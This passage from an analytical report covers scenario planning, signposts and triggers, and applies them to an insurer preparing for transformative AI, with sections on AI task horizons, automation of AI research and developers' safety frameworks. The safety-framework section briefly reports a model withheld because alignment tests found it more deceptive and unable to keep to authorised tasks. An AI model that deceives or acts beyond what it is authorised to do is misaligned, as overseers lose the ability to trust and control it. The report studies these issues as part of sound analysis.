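If the share of claims a rival settles by software doubles every year, an insurer that needs 33 months to respond has to start by the time that share reaches 7 per cent. A share that small would not alarm many directors. In the fastest case the share goes from nothing to half in 25 months, so no signpost could give the insurer enough warning. The pilot helps in every case, so preparation can help more than a better indicator. The pilot also lets the board wait for stronger evidence, which means fewer false alarms.

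### Assumption-Based Planning

In RAND's Assumption-Based Planning, planners find the assumptions that could fail, then define signposts, *shaping actions* and *hedging actions*. A shaping action tries to make an assumption hold, or occasionally to make it fail. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. Dewar's 2002 book on the method gives the example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is shaping, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging.

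Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, but they found this hard to achieve. At an army workshop, officers imagined a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as peacekeeper. They couldn't find a single event that would clearly show this world arriving. One UN intervention would prove little, so planners would have to weigh instances for and against and make a judgment. Signposts were easier to find for technical assumptions. After an opponent demonstrates a way to defeat precision weapons, it still has to build and field the system, and the usual delay between demonstration and fielding gives planners a rough timetable.

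They also give planners a test for whether to act now or wait. Planners first ask whether they will get a warning that the assumption is failing. If so, they ask whether it will come early enough for them to finish the action. If not, they ask whether they could finish the action quickly after the failure. If the answer to this second question is no, the action belongs in the current plan, as the insurer's lease terms do.

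Shell's planners thought Soviet reform plausible, and the company acted without waiting to see whether it would happen. It worked to cut the cost of its Troll gas platform and declined to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. This is Schwartz's account, and Shell may have had other reasons to be careful.

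Evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar concedes that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count, and points instead to planners' astonishment when someone shows them what they have been assuming. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the boom would continue without a break. He was taken aback and agreed to look at a downturn, but the market turned before the company had done so properly, so the finding came too late to use.

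### Adaptive pathways

Planners often know how much change an action can withstand without knowing when that change will come. An engineer can calculate the sea level at which a dyke stops meeting its safety standard, but not the year the sea will reach it. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) built a planning method on this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They call the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives an *adaptation tipping point*, and the date those conditions arrive a sell-by date. This date varies between scenarios, and a rough range is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

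Planners then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with tipping points as terminal stations and transfer stations where they can switch to another action. In one illustration, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Actions A and D work for a century in every scenario. Action B works for about five more years, after which planners must switch again. Action C works for the century in all but one scenario, so it may be worth the risk if it is much cheaper and planners can still switch later.

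Each plan also has signposts and triggers. When a trigger is reached, planners may defend the plan without changing it, correct it, exploit an opportunity or reassess the whole plan. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method in models of water management in the Rhine delta and concluded that it deserved more testing. The method suits problems where planners can calculate a limit, as they can for a dyke or an insurer's capital but not for a company's reputation with its customers.

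### The Thames Estuary

The longest-running practical example is the plan to protect London from tidal floods until 2100, published in 2012 by the Environment Agency, which handles flood protection in England. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes when a dangerous tide approaches. As the sea rises, it will have to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance, and the agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. It wants higher walls upstream before closures reach that limit, so that the barrier can let ordinary high tides through.

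The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of flood walls, property numbers and public attitudes. An early review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), explains that staff check them after five years, before a full review of the plan in year ten. The cycle then repeats.

The number of closures is a poor signpost because it varies so much from year to year. By early 2021 the barrier had closed nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, or about five times a year, but 50 of those closures came in 2013–14. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), its report on the ten-year indicators, found no statistically significant increase in closures. Staff therefore use sea level projections, which give a much clearer signal, to estimate when they will reach the limit. At Southend, near the river's mouth, the sea rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and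 by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. Brand and Haigh describe a newer tool that runs many simulations, which also allow for tidal cycles, storm surges and better forecasting, and gives a range of closures instead of one figure.

When the projections change, the agency keeps the planned heights of the walls and moves the dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the results of the first full review:

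| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| New or upgraded barrier in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The most instructive change is to the planning time. The downstream deadline did not move, but the latest date to start planning went from 2035 to somewhere between 2025 and 2030. The error was in the estimate of how long people take to agree on a wall, so a planner who monitored only the sea would have missed it.

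The barrier itself may now need replacing earlier than planned. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a *Financial Times* report, cites unnamed officials who say a replacement may be needed between 2050 and 2060, because heavy use has worn the barrier out faster and got in the way of repairs. They expect closures to reach the Environment Agency's limit of 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the upstream walls are due. The 2023 plan allowed thirty years from choosing a replacement to having it in operation. On that schedule, a barrier needed in 2060 has to be chosen by 2030, and one needed in 2050 had to be chosen by 2020. The government could go faster, since the present barrier was working by 1982, ten years after Parliament authorised it. But before that authorisation, engineers and officials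 had spent much of the two decades since the 1953 flood arguing about what to build.

Reviews have mostly kept to their cycle but missed their dates. The Environment Agency published its indicator findings in February 2021, promised the updated plan for 2022 and delivered it in April 2023. The sea rose by about 8 millimetres in the 26 months between the findings and the plan, so the delay did little harm. The agency published a summary of the fifteen-year monitoring review in August 2026, on the web page of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The plan has shown that an organisation can keep monitoring for over a decade and change its deadlines when the evidence changes, but not yet that a government will pay for a new barrier on time. Its review cycle would also be much too slow for anything that doubled every year.

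### Pandemic phases in 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for influenza when a new strain, swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Phase 5 meant that a virus was spreading between people in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant community outbreaks in another region as well. The scale measured where the virus was spreading but not how ill it made people.

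WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 two days later. It stayed at phase 5 for six weeks while the virus spread in Japan and elsewhere. At the World Health Assembly in May, Britain and other countries asked WHO to consider severity before going further, because a phase 6 declaration would activate several governments' contracts with vaccine makers. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries.

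The illness was mild for most people. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated about 6 million people, and critics accused WHO of serving the drug companies. An independent committee reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of this. But it called the phases needlessly complicated and criticised WHO for having no consistent way to describe severity. In 2013 WHO cut the scale to four phases and told countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

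That prevented another false alarm, but it also removed the alarm that governments shared. WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency, its highest formal alert, on 30 January 2020. Many governments did little until March, when its director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that by then had no legal consequences. Member states agreed in 2024 to add a formal "pandemic emergency" to the international rules, and it took effect in September 2025. Severity is hard to include in a trigger because doctors can't measure it well in the first weeks, when vaccine orders matter most. Governments might have done better to keep phase 6 as the trigger for reserving vaccine and to wait for data on severity before buying all of it.

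### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 per cent, had fallen to 7 per cent. The Bank wanted households and firms to feel safe borrowing. It listed conditions that would end the promise early, such as a forecast of inflation at 2.5 per cent or more, and stressed that it would reconsider the rate at 7 per cent but would not automatically raise it.

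The Bank expected to wait about three years. Official figures published in April 2014, eight months after the announcement, put unemployment at 6.9 per cent. The forecasters had assumed that as the economy recovered, firms would get more output from their existing workers, but firms hired more people instead.

The Bank expected unemployment to cross the threshold, so in February 2014 it replaced the threshold with a broader judgement about spare capacity in the economy. It also said that rate rises would be gradual when they came. It next changed rates in August 2016, when it cut them. The first rise came in November 2017, with unemployment at 4.3 per cent.

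Keeping rates low in 2014 was defensible, because inflation had fallen below the Bank's 2 per cent target and wages were barely growing. Choosing unemployment as the signpost was less defensible. The Bank used it as a measure of spare capacity, which depended on a productivity forecast that proved wrong within months. Some people who planned around the 7 per cent figure expected unemployment to take three years to reach it, and others expected rates to rise once it did, but neither happened.

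### Five ways to fail

*The sign comes too late.* After a wave of savings bank failures, the US Congress required regulators in 1991 to intervene as a bank's capital fell through set levels, and normally to close the bank within 90 days once its capital was critically low. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because capital falls only after loans have gone bad. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised just before it collapsed. Some assumptions fail without warning. Dewar and colleagues cite the anti-tank weapons that surprised Israel in the 1973 war, and conclude that planners facing this kind of threat should hedge at once.

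*The sign is noisy.* Averaging barrier closures over several years would stop one stormy winter from setting off a false alarm, but it would also delay detection. If closures jumped permanently from 5 a year to 60, a ten-year average would not pass 50 until the ninth year. Planners usually do better by tracking a steadier cause of what they care about, as the agency did with sea level.

*Somebody manipulates the measure.* European Union countries promise to keep government deficits below 3 per cent of output, and the EU can open a formal procedure against a country that exceeds the limit. In 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7 per cent. That October a new government admitted it would be more than 12 per cent, and the final figure was above 15. The EU then gave its statistics office stronger powers to inspect national accounts. The insurer's signpost could be manipulated too, because a rival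 that wants to impress investors may exaggerate how many claims its software settles. Signs that are costly to fake, such as a rival's price cuts or closed offices, are more reliable but usually arrive later.

*People reinterpret the threshold after it is crossed.* WHO and the Bank of England both did this, and both had good reasons. But the people who bear the burden of a response always have good reasons to reinterpret the threshold, so an outsider can rarely tell an honest correction from an excuse. It helps to write down beforehand what evidence would justify an override. WHO could have listed mild illness in the first outbreaks, and the Bank could have listed weak wage growth.

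*Nobody has the authority to act.* The Environment Agency aims to keep 98 per cent of the estuary's 3,000 or more fixed defences in their target condition. By 2021 the share had fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 per cent. The agency could prioritise repairs to its own substandard walls, but it maintains only 12 per cent of the defences. In London, an 1879 act lets it repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Outside London, it has no express power to make owners do the work and can only ask them to contribute.

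### Automatic action or compulsory review

The organisation must also decide whether crossing the threshold sets off the action or only a meeting. American stock exchanges stop trading for fifteen minutes when the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020, without anyone having to approve it. An automatic trigger removes the delay of making a decision, avoids an argument in the middle of a crisis and lets others know in advance what will happen. But few planners have a measure as exact as a share index, or an action that does so little harm when taken by mistake.

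The argument for reviewing a threshold is that it reflects what people believed when they set it. If the Bank of England had bound itself to raise interest rates when unemployment fell to 7 per cent, it would have raised them in 2014, when inflation was already below target. But a review may lead only to another review. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the EU's deficit limit. The European Commission recommended the next step in the disciplinary procedure against them, but the decision belonged to the member states' finance ministers, who suspended the procedure.

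The choice depends mainly on the cost of a false alarm compared with the cost of delay. Say the insurer's pilot would cost £2 million. Starting it automatically saves the three months the board would spend deciding, and at a loss of £60 million a year those months are worth £15 million if the threat is real. Even if the board could spot every false alarm, which is generous to the board, automatic action is better when the chance *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

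15p > 2(1 − p)

which means any *p* above about 12 per cent. The same arithmetic for dismissing 3,000 claims staff would come out very differently, because the insurer could not easily get them back.

A default falls between an automatic action and a review. The action goes ahead on a stated date unless the board votes to stop it and records why. The insurer might start the pilot automatically when a rival reaches 7 per cent, sign the full software contract by default at 15 per cent, and hold a compulsory review before it dismisses anyone. If the board can't agree, the insurer gets the software under a default but not under a review.

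## Which signposts and triggers could show that transformative AI is near?

The insurer's rivals will buy their claims software from AI companies, or from suppliers that use those companies' models. Signs of a coming change should therefore appear first in AI laboratories and in investment in them, and last in the insurance market. Early signs give more notice but are less specific to any one business, so a planner needs both early and late signs.

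Sarma and colleagues sort the signs into five domains and link each to a question that divides forecasters:

| Domain | State in early 2026 | What to watch | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones | Tests that AI can't pass from memory | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Large reported gains in programming; people still chose the strategy | Share of research tasks automated; AI's part in new ideas | Will AI speed up its own development? |
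| Economic value | Some workers more productive; nothing visible in national statistics | Depth of adoption; productivity | How far does use lag behind capability? |
| Spending on compute | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Cost of runs and the gains they bring | Do bigger runs bring smaller returns? |
| Skills that matter for security | Broad knowledge; limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Official tests in areas such as hacking and biology | When does knowledge become a practical threat? |

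The first row went out of date within months, because by September AI had solved the famous mathematical problem that Todd describes.

### Task time horizons

The best-known measure of capability comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which tested AI systems on 170 tasks. METR has since enlarged the set to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

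1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task. The geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
2. An AI system tries each task six times, and software checks the results. Staff look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 or 80 per cent.

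The curve has two parameters for each system: *h*, the 50 per cent horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 12 × 0.25, or 3 hours, and the 99 per cent horizon is 12 ÷ 99 hours, or about 7 minutes. The 7-minute figure is only a rough guide, because METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. Estimating them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. But an insurer that can tolerate one wrong decision in a hundred should still care more about the 99 per cent horizon than about the 12 hours.

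A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. A system with this horizon succeeds at such tasks about half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, such as a contractor on the first day, so an experienced employee who knows the company's systems would often be much faster.

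The rise in AI time horizons that the Government Office for Science quotes, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. The office warns that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply equal autonomy on other tasks. The statistician William Fithian also found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 4 minutes to 30 therefore takes little improvement, yet it accounts for about three of the seven and a half doublings.

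METR's tests then had too few long tasks to measure longer horizons reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, measured in May 2026, at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR in November, updates the tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

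METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large would set off a trigger based on them about four months early or late.

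A larger difficulty is that clean test tasks may be much easier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates built on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google about tasks inside those companies. For September, the METR-based estimate of the task length at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. This objection is serious because if more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over can't be done at all, no system could reach 80 per cent success at any length.

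Other evidence supports Naam's, though less dramatically. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own use, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks scored 17 points apart on these tasks, so a planner can't safely use a benchmark even to rank products.

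### Automation of AI research

Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. It could give the insurer a year or more of warning, because better models have to become products before they can settle claims. But only the developers can measure this speed-up directly.

The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anyone who followed only released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a pattern of one jump followed by steady progress, but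 that the pattern no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Capability grows with compute as well as with better methods, so if better methods supply the whole increase, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up:

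2² = 4, and 3² = 9

Discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates about tenfold. She calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends on the simple assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

In September OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its November figures were uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), AI systems completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 per cent of the time at complex programming for running models.

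Experiments can measure the effect of a better model without relying on researchers' impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on a single programming task, so its result isn't the total speed-up from AI.

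### Use in firms and economic statistics

Surveys of firms and workers measure use most directly. The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and in autumn 2025 about one in ten said yes. This doesn't measure how much they use it, so an insurer whose marketing team drafted one leaflet with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its claims department. User counts have a similar weakness. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, but they include people using it for everyday questions such as recipes. The share of work tasks done with AI, 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025, is more informative, and the share that AI completes unaided would be better still.

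AI use in other industries might give the insurer a year or two of warning. Use by direct competitors gives much less, so the insurer's trigger for rivals' claims has to go off at 7 per cent.

National statistics come still later, and by autumn 2026 they showed no large effect of AI. Statistics offices publish these figures weeks or months late and then revise them. Productivity can also fall at first when companies adopt a new technology, because they spend time and money reorganising before they benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A flat figure could therefore mean that AI is having little effect, or that companies are preparing for a large one.

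Sarma and colleagues think governments can use such statistics to decide when to help workers, provided they prepare that help beforehand. A finance ministry that waits for unemployment to rise before designing a retraining scheme will be years late.

### Investment and interest rates

Capital spending is one sign of what investors expect from AI. Spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and four of them spent roughly $400 billion in 2025. Companies publish these figures every quarter, and they have to order chips and build data centres well before using them, so investment can give years of notice. Sarma and colleagues rate investment and compute among the most robust signals, meaning that they are consistent and independent, not that they predict dates accurately. Investors can all be wrong at once, and compute is necessary for better AI but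 doesn't guarantee it. Optimistic forecasts also attract investment, so a planner who counts both may be counting the same opinion twice.

Interest rates could in theory warn earlier than anything else. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and that people who expect to die have hardly any. Either belief should push up long-term interest rates after inflation. In the simplest version,

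real interest rate = impatience + growth + yearly risk of extinction

If investors came to expect that growth would rise from 2 to 10 per cent for the last ten years of a 30-year bond, the bond's average rate would rise by 8 × 10 ÷ 30, or 2.7 percentage points. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about 2.5 per cent in late 2025. Impatience of 1 per cent and ordinary growth of 2 per cent would explain more than that, which leaves little room for an expected AI boom. Bond buyers may be slow to notice one coming, or may be betting on AI through shares. The bigger problem is that government borrowing and central banks also move these yields, which rose by more than a percentage point in the first half of 2022 because central banks were fighting inflation.

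### How near are RAND's two triggers?

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make planners revise any scenario in which AGI is far away. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. On METR's tests, the best systems can complete tasks of about a week with 50 per cent success. If this time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass two weeks around March 2027, though the horizon for 80 per cent success will take longer to get there. On the internal work that Naam examined, the 80 per cent horizon was still in minutes. The RAND criterion is a demonstrated capacity, so a test result should count, but a board should decide whether it does before the result arrives.

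The other trigger is AI automating more than half of AI research. Measured by volume of work, the two leading companies may already have passed it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI says its AI systems do three days of work for every day its researchers do, or 75 per cent of the total. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up implies a higher share. If AI takes over a share *a* of researchers' work without using any of their time, and the rest takes as long as before, their speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − *a*), so a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90 per cent of the work.

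However, much of the AI's work is extra experiments that nobody would have had time to run, so these figures overstate how much of the researchers' previous work it has taken over. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anyone who considers those decisions the core of research would say the trigger is some way off. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks full automation has come much closer, but doubts that it would necessarily lead to runaway progress, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research.

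Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and governments did not change policy dramatically after any one of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and when AI crosses one, experts argue about what it means. The warning is sound for expensive government measures. But nobody had planned a response to AI passing the examinations, so the lack of one is weak evidence against triggers that do have a planned response. Even in the RAND report, planners are supposed to set explicit triggers for reassessment, and a firm can go further where the action costs little, as the insurer does with its pilot.

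### Developers' safety frameworks

Several AI companies have set trigger points for themselves in *safety frameworks*. In these, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model that might have it. The safeguards take months to build, so the developer has to start before any model reaches the trigger point.

Anthropic applied its framework in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. TEPCO's managers had treated the same kind of doubt as a reason to wait, but Anthropic added software that detects and blocks dangerous conversations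 as they happen, and tightened its controls against theft of the model.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Reuters reported, giving up a planned October release. The reason was the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous skill. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, the month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

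Critics object that developers judge their own models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had at least given METR private material, and most companies face no such review.

Developers can also change their own rules. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard, so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to its systems, days before announcing that Opus 4 would meet it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. He has a point about competition,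 but a promise that lapses when rivals speed up will fail in the conditions it was written for.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a company's threshold for automated research. Since July 2026, Anthropic's threshold has required progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. METR estimates a speedup of about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, but it measures against the recent past, which may not be the fastest earlier period. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Thresholds also differ between companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement much further away, at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

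### Five signposts for the insurer

An ordinary firm can't test for bioweapons or audit a laboratory, but it can watch a few signs at different distances from its business. The insurer might choose these:

| Signpost | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly test of the best available AI on 200 of its own past disputed claims | AI agrees with senior staff as often as they agree with one another | Head of claims | Stop hiring permanent claims staff within a month |
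| AI developers' reports on their own research | Two developers say that AI has at least doubled their pace | Chief risk officer | Repeat the reverse stress test within 60 days; review all five signposts monthly |
| Share of claims that a rival settles without staff | 7 per cent, then 15 | Chief operating officer | Start the pilot at 7; sign the software contract at 15 unless the board votes to stop it |
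| Rents for sublet offices near headquarters | A fall of 10 per cent in a year | Property director | Offer spare floors to tenants within three months |
| Yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds | A rise of one percentage point in six months | Finance director | Report on whether AI explains it; revalue subsidiaries with a yearly chance that their cash flows end |

Only the 7 per cent comes from a calculation, which relies on a guess that the rival's share doubles every year. The claims test needs the least judgement, because the insurer's own staff set the standard. Even so, if the true rate of agreement is 90 per cent, a sample of 200 claims will usually give a result between 86 and 94 per cent. Senior staff might also agree with one another and all be wrong.

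The other thresholds are judgements about how many false alarms the insurer can tolerate. Requiring two developers to report a doubling protects it from one company's exaggerated claims but could delay its warning by months. Office rents might fall because of a recession or a new building nearby, but the property director would want to find tenants in either case. The choice of signpost owners is also a judgement, and the board should give each owner a budget along with the responsibility.

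Transformative AI has never arrived, so no one can check these thresholds against past cases, but the insurer can find out how often each would have been triggered over the past twenty years. The bond signpost would have been triggered in 2022, and the finance director would have spent a few days on the false alarm.

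## Does scenario planning change what organisations decide?

The insurer assigns an owner and an action to each of its signposts. Most scenario exercises assign neither, so a board could complete one and then make the same decisions it would have made anyway. The evidence on whether this happens comes from case histories, a few experiments and comparisons of companies' profits. The best-known case is Shell and the 1973 oil shock.

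### What Shell's planners wrote

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that Shell's executives abandoned the system in the early 1970s, partly because many of the company's commitments ran far beyond six years.

Scenarios replaced the system. Wack recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that his team's first full set mostly combined obvious uncertainties, and directors could not use it. The team then worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave some in the ground. Because demand was also rising fast, the planners concluded that producers would hold back supply and prices would jump.

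In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios to the company's top management. Three described a disruption of oil supplies around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The others described how the world might avoid one. The most instructive of these needed three "miracles" at once: huge discoveries in every region, producers willing to pump whatever consumers wanted, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity. Managers who expected business as usual could see how much they were taking for granted. The insurer's planners could do the same by listing everything that would have to go right for its offices to stay full until 2041.

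Shell's planners foresaw the kind of event better than its date or size. The embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than they expected. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, notes that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, and oil cost more than $10 in 1974. Even so, those scenarios came closer than a Shell report from January 1971, which had not allowed for anything above $2.75 by 1975.

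### What Shell's managers did

Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios in the months that followed. Even those could not have changed much before the embargo, which came thirteen months after the presentation, because a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service. Any advantage Shell had must have come mostly from recognising the shock quickly and responding sensibly. In 1973 the planners had warned refinery managers that their industry was about to start growing slowly, and the embargo that October gave the managers reason to believe them.

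In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says it gained billions of dollars by selling refineries or not replacing them. Nobody can check what its managers would have done without the scenarios, and other oil companies also closed refineries when demand fell.

Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, describes a useful but more modest influence. He says the scenarios mainly cooled unfounded enthusiasm for heavy investment. He used them to persuade the chemicals planners that a rise in orders was only customers restocking, and in 1981 to discourage an expansion of refining. He also describes a costly purchase in 1973 of half of an American reactor business, after one of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking a much larger share of the world's energy. Shell left the business in 1981, having concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jimmy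 Davidson, who had been Shell's head of planning, said that the scenario work led directly to the investments in coal and nuclear power. This is the clearest link between a Shell scenario and a large investment.

Jefferson is writing from memory, and his account favours him. He says he had privately guessed a price of $10 to $12, and that Wack ignored his warnings about Iran before the 1979 revolution. Most of the other witnesses also had an interest in the story. Wack was a consultant by the time he published his account, and Peter Schwartz, who later ran Shell's scenario team, went on to sell the method to other companies. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, worked from Wack's papers and describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios, helped by a corporate history that Shell paid for. She argues that their main purpose was to shape how managers, governments and the public saw the future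 of oil. Shell's planners did brief the governments of the main consuming countries before the shock, though Wack expected them to react only after it.

Scenario planning's success in 1973 did not give it a lasting influence on Shell's decisions. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, report that top management largely ignored the team's work in the 1980s and that the team came close to closure at least three times. Vecchiato studied Shell's ventures in Russia between 1994 and 2016 and found that scenarios had helped managers there, much as they had in 1973. The scenarios missed some major events, but they had prepared managers for the growing importance of gas and a more interventionist government, so managers noticed these changes and responded well. A study of one company's ventures in one country can't show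 how often this happens.

If scenarios mainly help managers recognise an event once it begins, they are most useful when the organisation can still act then. The insurer would need about 33 months to buy software and retrain its staff, so recognising the event would not be enough to protect it from a fast-moving rival.

### Scenarios that managers set aside

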